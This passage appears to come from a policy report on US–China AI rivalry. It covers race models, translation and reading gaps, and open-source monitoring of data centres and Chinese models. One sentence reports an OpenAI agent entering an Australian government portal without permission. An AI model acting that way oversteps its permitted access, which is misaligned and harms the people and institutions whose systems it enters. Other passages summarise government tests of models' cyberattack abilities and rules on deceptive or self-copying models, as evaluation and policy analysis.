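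Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem in *Racing to Ruin*. Each of two firms advances its technology at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can wipe out both. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

When the firms can observe each other instantly, they stop in time. Fudenberg and Koh identify a point beyond which continuing isn't worth the danger, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. Any firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither continues past it.

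Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the rival keeps gaining on the firm that stopped, and both remain in danger. In one of their examples, a race would end in disaster after one unit of time on average. If current profits flow at a rate of 1, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth 1.18. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time.

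That is a very lenient requirement, because it gives each firm complete confidence that its rival is rational and will stop once the news arrives. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm fear that its rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. Under this fear, faster news can make things worse before it makes them better. Take the same example with each firm giving its rival only an 8% chance of being rational:

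- If news takes longer than about 2.3 units on average, two rational firms can agree on a date and stop together, though racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster. Each would rather keep going for a short time and check that the other has really stopped.
- If it takes less than about 0.56 units, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will follow quickly.

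A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop on a set date, because each side would be tempted to wait for proof. The 8% chance is low because stopping together is worth so much in the example, and the firms would need more trust if they had less to gain from it.

Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same delay and the same level of trust, so they don't address what happens when one firm can observe its rival more quickly. Their formulas suggest that a firm's willingness to stop first depends on how quickly its rival notices. If B notices A's stop after half a unit of time on average, A needs to believe there is at least an 8% chance that B is rational before it would stop first. If A takes four units to notice B's stop, B needs to believe the chance that A is rational is at least 30%. The temptation to wait for proof is also stronger for the firm that observes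 its rival more quickly. So the firm that is easier for its rival to watch is better placed to stop first.

Whether the United States or China is easier to monitor depends on which activity is being stopped. If American laboratories stopped publishing a line of research, Chinese readers would probably notice soon, but a pause in training an unreleased model could go unnoticed for months. A pause in training would be easier to notice at a Chinese laboratory that usually publishes its models, though a missing release might also mean a technical failure or a decision to keep the model private.

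*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the secrecy of unreleased models. It assumes that each firm can change its speed at any time, and that danger arises only when the leading firm's technology passes a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with the threshold, and if it is high, they keep pace. When firms' internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a longer delay before deployment makes keeping pace harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

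In a summary of the field, Haotian Ding groups these models with Emery-Xu and colleagues' model and *The simple game theory of AI race*, a 2026 working paper by Biais, Landier and Vives. Ding describes these as models in which something outside the players' control determines how well they can observe each other. Governments and companies, however, can choose much of what they hide.

If the hidden-lag argument is right, a side that alone keeps powerful models unreleased for long periods has more temptation to cheat, and its rival has more reason to suspect cheating. American labs that withhold dangerous models for safety may therefore make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, unless they find a way to show their Chinese counterparts what the models can do. But in a decisive race between close rivals, that disclosure could set off the scramble that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman feared.

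## Translation and what each side reads of the other

In the race models, news of a rival simply arrives. In practice, much of what the United States and China could learn about each other is in documents that somebody has to find, translate, read and interpret, and knowledge can go missing at each stage. Three different gaps can result:

- *Untranslated text.* Nobody has put the document into a language the other side reads.
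- *Unread text.* A readable version exists, but the people who need it never open it.
- *Misread text.* People read it and take it to mean something its authors didn't intend, as with the abstract that reported "limited evidence".

Hiring more translators fixes only the first of these.

### Who cites whom

Citations are an indirect measure of reading, but researchers can count millions of them. In their study of AI patents on VoxChina, Hanming Fang, Xian Gu, Hanyin Yan and Wu Zhu first had to identify which patents were about AI. The American patent office's own classifier finds fewer than 40% of AI patents, and about 60% of the patents it flags are not about AI. They trained a language model that finds 91% of AI patents, and 97% of those it flags are correct. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* reports that, by this count, China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United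 States granted 48,197.

With totals that far apart, raw citation counts would mislead, because inventors have many more Chinese patents to cite. Fang and his co-authors therefore use a *relative citation propensity*. Suppose that in one year Chinese AI patents cite American patents 300 times and Chinese patents 400 times, and that 1,000 American and 2,000 Chinese patents already exist. That is 0.3 citations per American patent and 0.2 per Chinese patent, so the propensity is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Chinese inventors are then 1.5 times as likely to cite a given American patent as a given Chinese one. A value of 1 would mean they were equally likely to cite either.

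China and the United States have both become more likely to cite each other's patents since about 2005, so they are still learning from each other. But compared with other patents from the same country, Chinese AI patents draw more on American patents, and American AI patents draw less on Chinese ones. The imbalance is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and hardware looks more even. A citation doesn't prove that the inventor read the cited patent, since examiners add some citations.

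Citations between scientific papers are similarly lopsided. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, analysed 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022. Their model allowed for distance, how much each city publishes and its general attractiveness, which includes the quality of its research. Chinese papers cited American ones far more than the reverse, and American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. Other countries have become more inclined to cite Chinese research, but on balance they still cite it less than the model predicts.

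*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues, which found that American researchers cite Chinese papers less than other countries' papers even when the quality is the same. This suggests that better American work isn't the only reason Americans cite little Chinese work, and that they may be missing useful research. Language can't explain all of it either, since Chinese scientists publish a great deal in English. Much of the American gap in science therefore comes from papers Americans could read but don't, and translation wouldn't close it.

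These figures have two limits. First, Wu and colleagues' data end in 2022, before Chinese laboratories released the open-weight models that many American researchers now use. Second, papers and patents are technical documents, so a laboratory can follow its rival's algorithms closely while its government knows little about the rival country's politics.

### Languages, students and databases

The numbers of people who can read the other side's documents are even more unequal. Nearly every Chinese pupil studies English at school. The Modern Language Association counted about 61,000 enrolments in Chinese courses at American colleges in 2013 and about 46,000 in 2021. According to the Institute of International Education, American universities had about 277,000 Chinese students in 2023–24, while China had more than 11,000 American students in 2018–19 and fewer than 500 in 2022–23. The pandemic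 explains much of that drop, and the number has probably recovered somewhat since, but the drop still means fewer American analysts who have studied in China ten years later.

Moving scientists between countries may do more to build working relationships than to change what their colleagues read. Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 scientists who moved abroad once. After the move, the scientists worked mainly with people in their new country, but the mix of countries citing them changed only slightly.

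The Chinese state has also run an Institute of Scientific and Technical Information since 1956, whose staff collect and summarise foreign research for Chinese scientists and officials. Foreigners, meanwhile, find some Chinese sources harder to reach. In April 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic writing, suspended foreign universities' access to parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference papers.

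### Who does the translating

Americans outside government mostly rely on a few small projects to translate and explain Chinese AI policy. Ding's newsletter had reached its 361st issue by early June 2026, more than eight years after it began, according to its archive. DigiChina, now at Stanford University, began by translating Chinese technology policy, including the 2017 national AI plan. It also gathers specialists' comments, as in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published after the May 2026 summit. CSET publishes its own translations of Chinese government documents. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, writes in English about Chinese safety research and policy.

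The American government used to make many more translations of foreign material available to the public. Its Foreign Broadcast Information Service began monitoring foreign radio in 1941, and the Joint Publications Research Service, founded in 1957, translated books, newspapers and journals, mostly from communist countries. Scholars could read the results in libraries and later through World News Connection, a subscription service that the government closed at the end of 2013. Its intelligence agencies still translate, but mainly for officials, so a professor or an AI company that wants to check what a Chinese ministry wrote has to find a translation elsewhere.

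In 1955, with money from the National Science Foundation, the American Institute of Physics began publishing the leading Soviet physics journal in English from cover to cover, and translations of dozens of other Soviet journals followed. American scientists could then read Soviet work without knowing Russian, though often many months late. The US government also paid for research on machine translation, which drew wide attention in 1954 when Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences.

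A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed these efforts in 1966. It found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and federal funding for it largely ended. The committee also saw no shortage of translators. About ten years into a well-funded programme to deal with untranslated text, it was worried about a possible excess of translation, including work with no definite reader.

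The Cold War case provides little evidence on whether translation helps rivals cooperate. The sponsors of the translations wanted to keep up with Soviet science, and the arms agreements of the 1960s and 1970s had many other causes. The case does show that a government can close the translation gap for a whole field by funding translation, and that this funding can end.

### What machine translation has closed

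Anyone can now get a readable English version of a Chinese web page in seconds. For documents that foreigners can access, this nearly solves the problem of missing translations, and the side with fewer bilingual readers gains the most. It is less clear whether these translations are good enough for policy work. In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then had professional translators judge the same kind of output, and found that they preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences. Current language models are far better than the systems of 2018, but translations of policy texts still need to be judged in context, because the meaning of a phrase often depends on earlier documents that use it.

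Some errors come from the reader's lack of context, which translation doesn't supply. China Focus' *How Media Shapes Public Perceptions in the U.S. and China* describes a Chinese television journalist asking Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, about the "kill line" at Davos in January 2026. The phrase comes from video games, where it means the level of health at which one more blow finishes a character. Chinese social media users had adopted it to describe American households that one bad month could ruin. The question was in English, but Bessent apparently didn't know the term and responded by criticizing the Biden administration. The clip went viral in China as his response to the kill line.

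The same article gives an example of text that a foreigner wouldn't find. American newspapers used the Chinese word *zouxian*, "walking the route", for Chinese migrants' journeys through Latin America, but searching for it on mainstream Chinese platforms mostly turns up results about workers inspecting power lines.

Unread text remains the largest gap, because machine translation is cheap but people have no more time to read. In early June 2026, the archive of Ding's newsletter showed 68 likes for a late May issue on Anthropic's "dogma" about competition with China, and 15 for a March issue on a Chinese institute's safety evaluations of AI models. Likes are only a crude clue to what readers pay attention to. But the newsletter's readers are more interested in China than almost anyone else in America, and if even they respond more to rivalry than to safety tests, officials with less time may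 well do the same.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to pick one. English speakers in the field usually use "safety" for stopping an AI system from causing harm by accident or by its own behaviour, and "security" for defending against spies, hackers or hostile states.

China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), a commentary on the planned US–China dialogue, recommends that the two countries improve a system for assessing *anquan* risks. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". If the translator writes "safety", an American reader is likely to imagine engineers testing models together. "Security" suggests officials screening for foreign threats, which is much less welcome work to share with a rival. The surrounding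 text mentions malicious use and keeping systems under control, so the author may well mean both safety and security.

Chinese regulation also mixes the two. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, translated parts of a Chinese standard for generative AI whose title uses the word. The standard requires companies that offer such systems to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also lists content that violates "core socialist values" among the main risks, and requires companies to suspend users who enter three forbidden prompts in a row or five in a day.

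The passages that Wasil and Durgin translated suggest that this standard addresses deception, but only loosely. Its rule on forbidden prompts is exact and easy to enforce, while the one on deception requires only attention and caution. An American who reads the title as "AI safety requirements" could wrongly conclude that China already regulates the dangers that worry American researchers. If the title is translated as "security requirements", a reader who sees the list of banned political speech could dismiss the document as censorship and miss the clause on deception.

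The ambiguity also affects Chinese readers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which many people took as a sign that its priorities had changed. A Chinese translation that used *anquan* for both names would hide the name change.

This problem is manageable. Specialists know about it, a translator can add a note, and readers can find the ambiguity by asking a language model. American and Chinese experts began publishing a bilingual glossary in 2024 for cases like this. The ambiguity causes the most trouble for people who read only one English version and don't know that the translator made a choice.

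### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

In September 2026 Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Each government then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both in English:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
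| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Apart from these terms, the two texts match almost word for word. Donald Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and has proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used the new name and also said that both leaders had agreed to adopt it, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). American news outlets largely repeated the name, although *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) put it in quotation marks.

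Readers of Chinese sources got a different picture. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's bulletin on the outcome, mentions only "artificial intelligence". When journalists asked about the American wording, "super intelligence", a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that the parties could talk more "to seek consensus". HKCNA's Chinese-language report, *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026) ("Chinese Foreign Ministry: we respect the US wording 'super intelligence'"), gives the same account. The ministry avoided contradicting the White House but did not adopt the term, and its suggestion of more talks to seek consensus implies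 that the two leaders had not agreed on it.

The difference could matter because "super intelligence" can be translated into Chinese as *chaoji zhineng* (超級智能), the ordinary term for AI that far surpasses human beings. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, used that translation in *白宮：中美兩國元首同意將相關新興技術稱為“超級智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), its Chinese-language report on what the White House had said. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants. A Chinese reader who knows that debate could conclude that the Americans want to discuss only AI of that kind.

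This could cause practical trouble in the channel for incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal without permission. That is an "AI incident", and it is also an "SI incident" in Trump's sense of the term, but not for a researcher who reserves the term for superhuman machines. Stan notes that the White House text doesn't define an incident, so the two governments will still have to agree on a definition in two languages.

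Sputnik's report also contains a smaller error, translating "by November 2026" as "before November" (11月前). Its readers would expect a meeting by the end of October, although their own government had announced one for November. Someone who didn't check the English could later accuse the Americans of missing a deadline they hadn't set.

Diplomats sometimes leave such differences in place deliberately. The English text of the 1979 communiqué that opened full diplomatic relations says that the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognise". Both governments have tolerated the difference for more than forty years, though they still argue about it. The "SI" wording may also last, or it may be dropped when the president who prefers it leaves office.

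The difference in wording probably did not mislead the two governments, since the ministry answered the White House within hours. But many members of the public see only one side's account. An American who read only the fact sheet would believe that Xi had accepted a new name for the technology. Five minutes on Xinhua's English site would have corrected that, so the obstacle was attention rather than translation.

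### What public statements reveal about intentions

Wasil and Durgin wanted to know whether American and Chinese experts worry about the same extreme risks. They searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, took further keywords such as "existential risk" and "alignment" from the results, and translated what they found. For American views, they drew mainly on policymakers and testimony to Congress. Some experts in both countries feared a rapid escalation in AI abilities and systems that escape human control. The Chinese material also dwelt on politically forbidden content, a concern with no counterpart in the American material.

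Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their comparison can show that the concern exists on both sides but not how common it is. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about human extinction as an influential minority, and say that their search wasn't systematic. The search dates from 2024, and they had no access to private discussions.

Even so, knowing that some people in a rival state take AI risks seriously is useful if, as in the race models, fear of a reckless rival leads a state to cut its own safety efforts. An American official who believes that nobody in Beijing takes these risks seriously would learn otherwise from a few translated pages.

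Statements about intentions are weaker evidence, because a government that planned to race would also say that it favours safety. Fearon gave the same reason for doubting announcements before a war. Documents are more informative to a foreign reader when their writers had a reason to be accurate, for example because they were instructing their own officials or imposing costs on their own companies. A binding standard is better evidence than a speech at a summit, and an internal complaint such as Li Guofei's essay on Tencent is better evidence than a press release. Translators who want to inform negotiators might therefore help more by translating regulations than speeches.

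Public texts can also reveal real disagreements. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The commentary on China Economic Net expresses hope that the same dialogue will help build rules for global governance. The commentary is a state-run website's opinion, but it fits the government's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which Wasil and Durgin quote as supporting talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The two sides want different things from the talks they have just agreed to hold. Reading each other's texts more carefully makes this difference clearer, which may help them avoid later accusations of bad faith but won't make them agree.

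### What propaganda and selection distort

Official media can present a rival's offer as evidence against the rival. Asia Times reported that before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both sides also dismissed warnings about AI as helping the other. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for stricter regulation and for cooperation with China, while also arguing that China must not become the dominant AI power. Chinese officials and state-backed media called the warnings "fearmongering" that would help the United States. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" that would help China.

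Framing also differs in ordinary news. A writer for China Focus counted headlines about the 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. About 70% of the Chinese headlines presented it as a turning point for cooperation, while about 65% of the American ones stressed risk or doubt. One person's rough count is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a perfect translation of the other side's headlines would give readers a skewed idea of the meeting.

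Friendly translators also select what they translate. Readers of ChinAI vote on some of the texts that Ding translates, and he wrote that the *Beijing Cultural Review*'s attack on "runaway tech capital" won by the widest margin in almost twenty rounds. He thought it worth translating because Chinese liberal intellectuals read and write for the journal, and the piece would show his readers how they see things. But a sharp essay about American greed will beat a technical standard in most votes, so an American who reads only the winners will think Chinese writing on AI is angrier than it is. By contrast, the Chinese outlet that cut Amodei's paragraph about the Communist Party made him sound friendlier than he was.

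### Whether shared concern becomes common knowledge

Even if translation lets each government learn that the other fears an AI disaster, that may not be enough for them to cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that cooperation often depends on common knowledge of a shared concern, meaning that both sides have the concern, both know that the other has it, both know that the other knows, and so on. They add that common knowledge may matter especially between countries with different languages and cultures. Their paper is about companies, and it argues for these claims without testing them.

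The game of doves and hawks shows how the problem arises. As before, each side gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.5 and the other gets −2. Suppose both governments would prefer restraint, but a government that hasn't read the other's documents is too suspicious to hold back. Each has a 70% chance of having read them, and neither knows whether the other has.

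Take a government that has done its reading and knows that its rival is well-meaning. It expects the rival to hold back only if the rival has done its reading too, so on average:

- holding back pays 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1
- racing pays 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

There is a 49% chance that both governments have read everything and understood it correctly, but even then they race, because neither knows that the other has done the reading. If each government's chance of having read the documents rises to 90%, holding back has a payoff of 0.7 and racing 0.45. Well-informed governments can then hold back together, and the threshold for this is 80%.

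The numbers are invented, but they suggest that reading a rival's work has limited value if the rival doesn't know you have read it. A Chinese official doesn't know whether anyone on the American negotiating team reads ChinAI or Concordia AI's reports, and an American can't tell which version of Amodei's essay reached Beijing. A joint public text is better because each signatory knows that the others have read it. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China signed, mentions the risk that advanced AI could escape its makers' control. Its language is vague and it binds nobody, but neither government can now easily believe that the other has never heard of the problem.

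A government can get some of the same effect alone by replying publicly to the other side's texts. When the Chinese ministry replied to the "super intelligence" wording, the White House learned that Beijing had read the fact sheet, noticed the change and chosen not to make an issue of it. If the two governments replied publicly to each other's safety standards and incident reports, each would know much more about what the other had understood.

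## Monitoring from open sources

Open-source monitoring means learning about a rival from lawfully available material, such as images, permits, chip sales, job advertisements, papers and released models. This material can help check what a government says about its AI plans, because data centres need land, electricity and cooling, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of them. Open-source monitoring needs no agreement with the rival, so it can begin long before the two sides trust each other enough to allow inspections.

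### What outsiders can see

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the combination of cooling units on the roof or alongside, rows of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation distinguishes these buildings from warehouses and factories. Repeated pictures of a site show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs.

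Permits add details that pictures lack. Diesel generators pollute, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number and size of its generators. Many owners install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to its power use. It is a worse guide for the largest sites, where backup sometimes covers much less of the power they need.

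Chip supply provides another check, because a country can fill hidden buildings only with chips it can make or obtain. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (a scarce component) in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of that of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. This estimate covers only chips Huawei makes, not Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that enforcing American chip policy requires a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something like it.

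Papers can describe what happens inside a data center. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The run would have taken about eight weeks and, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated in the paper that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many American commentators took it for the full cost of developing the model.

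Job advertisements and purchasing notices show what an organisation lacks. Researchers at CSET have used Chinese job advertisements to map where employers want AI workers, and in 2021 they studied 343 contracts for AI-related equipment for the Chinese military. Governments can cut off sources like these in a way they can't cut off satellite pictures. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that studies by American think tanks had prompted Beijing to restrict foreigners' access to Chinese corporate data.

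### Measuring Horinger against Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, combined several of these sources to compare two sites for Epoch AI. One is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest AI data centres in China. The other is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which they rank first in the world for computing capacity, although Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts another American site slightly ahead in power. They estimated Horinger's capacity in six steps:

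1. They bought high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. The buildings looked nearly identical, but those in the North zone had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, so they left that zone out.
2. They identified the cooling units on the four finished buildings in the other zones. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converted the type, size and number of units into power for computing equipment. The total was 286 megawatts.
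3. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" in an image, which show that fans are turning. Three of the four buildings were in use.
4. They allowed for empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, which leaves about 170 megawatts for the three working buildings.
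5. They inferred the chips from Huawei's sales over time, assuming four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
6. They converted these into "H100-equivalents", which measure computing power against Nvidia's H100 chip. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100. The total was 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

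Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates 1,112,000 H100-equivalents for the American site, so Horinger has about 7% of its capacity. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval for Horinger is about 3% to 13% of that capacity. The American figure is more certain because the owner's stock-market filing lists the processors, and Cottier and Bye had no such list for Horinger.

Horinger's working buildings have about 18% as much power for computing equipment as Colossus 2, but the American site gets roughly 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. An analyst who knew only the power figures would overestimate the Chinese site's computing capacity, relative to Colossus 2, by a factor of more than two.

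Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google building in Omaha, its model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the group had tuned the model on reference data, and its estimates can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Outsiders would also find the work hard to repeat exactly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

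The range for computing capacity is wider because capacity also depends on which chips the buildings hold and how full they are. If every rack were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, or just under 10% of Colossus 2. So the 7% figure is uncertain, but Colossus 2 is clearly far larger.

A comparison of two sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an interval of 30% to 79%, and most of its sites are American. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own estimate, so they have an interest in reporting this disagreement.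 They also report that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers, which images of China would not show. Even 200,000 H100s would be more than twice Horinger's capacity.

Chinese analysts can probably monitor American data centres more easily than American analysts can monitor Chinese ones, because Chinese analysts can read American permits and stock-market filings. ByteDance, China's biggest data-centre tenant, is private and files no annual report with American regulators, and most primary sources on Chinese data centres are in Chinese.

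### Running a rival's models

The Americans can monitor Chinese AI models more easily than the Chinese can monitor American ones. Most Chinese laboratories publish the code and weights of their models, as Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, so the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can download a Chinese model and test it on its own servers.

CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The testers sent no questions to Z.ai's servers, so the company couldn't see what they asked. They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. These are some of the results, in percent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

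| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School contest mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser software (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The two countries would look level to someone who saw only the mathematics scores. Z.ai rated its model's coding between that of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. A private test is more trustworthy in one way, because developers can't train on it. But Chinese officials can't check it, and they have reason to doubt an unpublished test from a rival government.

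CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyberattack skills. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a somewhat larger gap for a model that CAISI tested in April.

In July, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The main exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected systems more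 than to well-defended ones.

The institutes published their findings a week after Moonshot released the model. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, just as quickly, but the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department officials hesitated. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has since posted an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

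Chinese testers have less access. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese group has to reach their models through accounts or intermediaries elsewhere. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, has still scored American models alongside Chinese ones on a risk-monitoring platform launched in late 2025. But questions to a closed model go through its developer's servers, where the developer can read them and filter the answers. CAISI tested the American models with those filters switched off when it measured their capabilities. American officials have therefore tested leading models from both countries at close to their full capability, while Chinese officials can do this only with open-weight models, most of which are Chinese.

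The strongest American models are even harder to access. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai was less restrictive and published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of safety checks with chosen partners. If Chinese laboratories hold back their best models for longer, American testers will lose much of their advantage.

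### What stays hidden

Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same chips, and overhead images of the data center won't show the difference. Testing a released model also measures work that the laboratory has already finished. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 ready two months after GLM-5.2, so it was probably well into developing the new model while CAISI was testing the old one.

Safety practice is almost as hard to see. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but never refused when the testers simply set it to build attacks on browser software. These tests show how the model behaves, not whether anyone at Z.ai could have stopped the release. Chinese tests fill only part of the gap. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 test in which CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, evaluated 15 models from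 three Chinese companies. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk, but it anonymises most of the results it reports, so a foreign reader usually can't tell which models have safety problems.

Pictures of Horinger can't reveal intentions, because the servers Huawei describes there can train large models or answer users' questions. Epoch AI also often can't find out who rents a data centre.

### The missile gap

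The Cold War offers a well-documented test of what outside monitoring can do. Khrushchev's boasts about missile production worried Americans partly because they couldn't see most of the Soviet Union. American U-2 spy planes began photographing it in July 1956, but they made only about two dozen flights over Soviet territory before a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. American intelligence agencies put their shared judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, which changed as follows:

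| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 possible by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles at operational bases. Early forecasters had relied largely on what Soviet factories could build and on the belief that Moscow wanted a large force quickly. Western observers similarly inferred China's AI capabilities from the intentions stated in its 2017 AI plan.

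The first successful American spy satellite, part of the Corona programme, returned its film in August 1960. That one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The early Soviet missiles had to travel by rail because of their size, so analysts knew to search along the railways.

Wide coverage mattered because it made an empty search informative. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten missile bases and American planes had photographed a tenth of the places where a base could be. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so an empty search would prove little. If satellites had photographed half of those places, the chance would fall to 0.1%. Epoch AI covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, which seriously limits any claim that a country has no hidden data centre, though very large sites are harder to miss.

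Correcting the estimate ended the alarm but not the American build-up. The Kennedy administration knew by late 1961 that the United States was well ahead, but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American forecasters then made the opposite mistake. They could count existing Soviet missile silos from satellite images but could not see how many more Moscow intended to dig. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that during the 1960s they had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

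### The transparency-security trade-off

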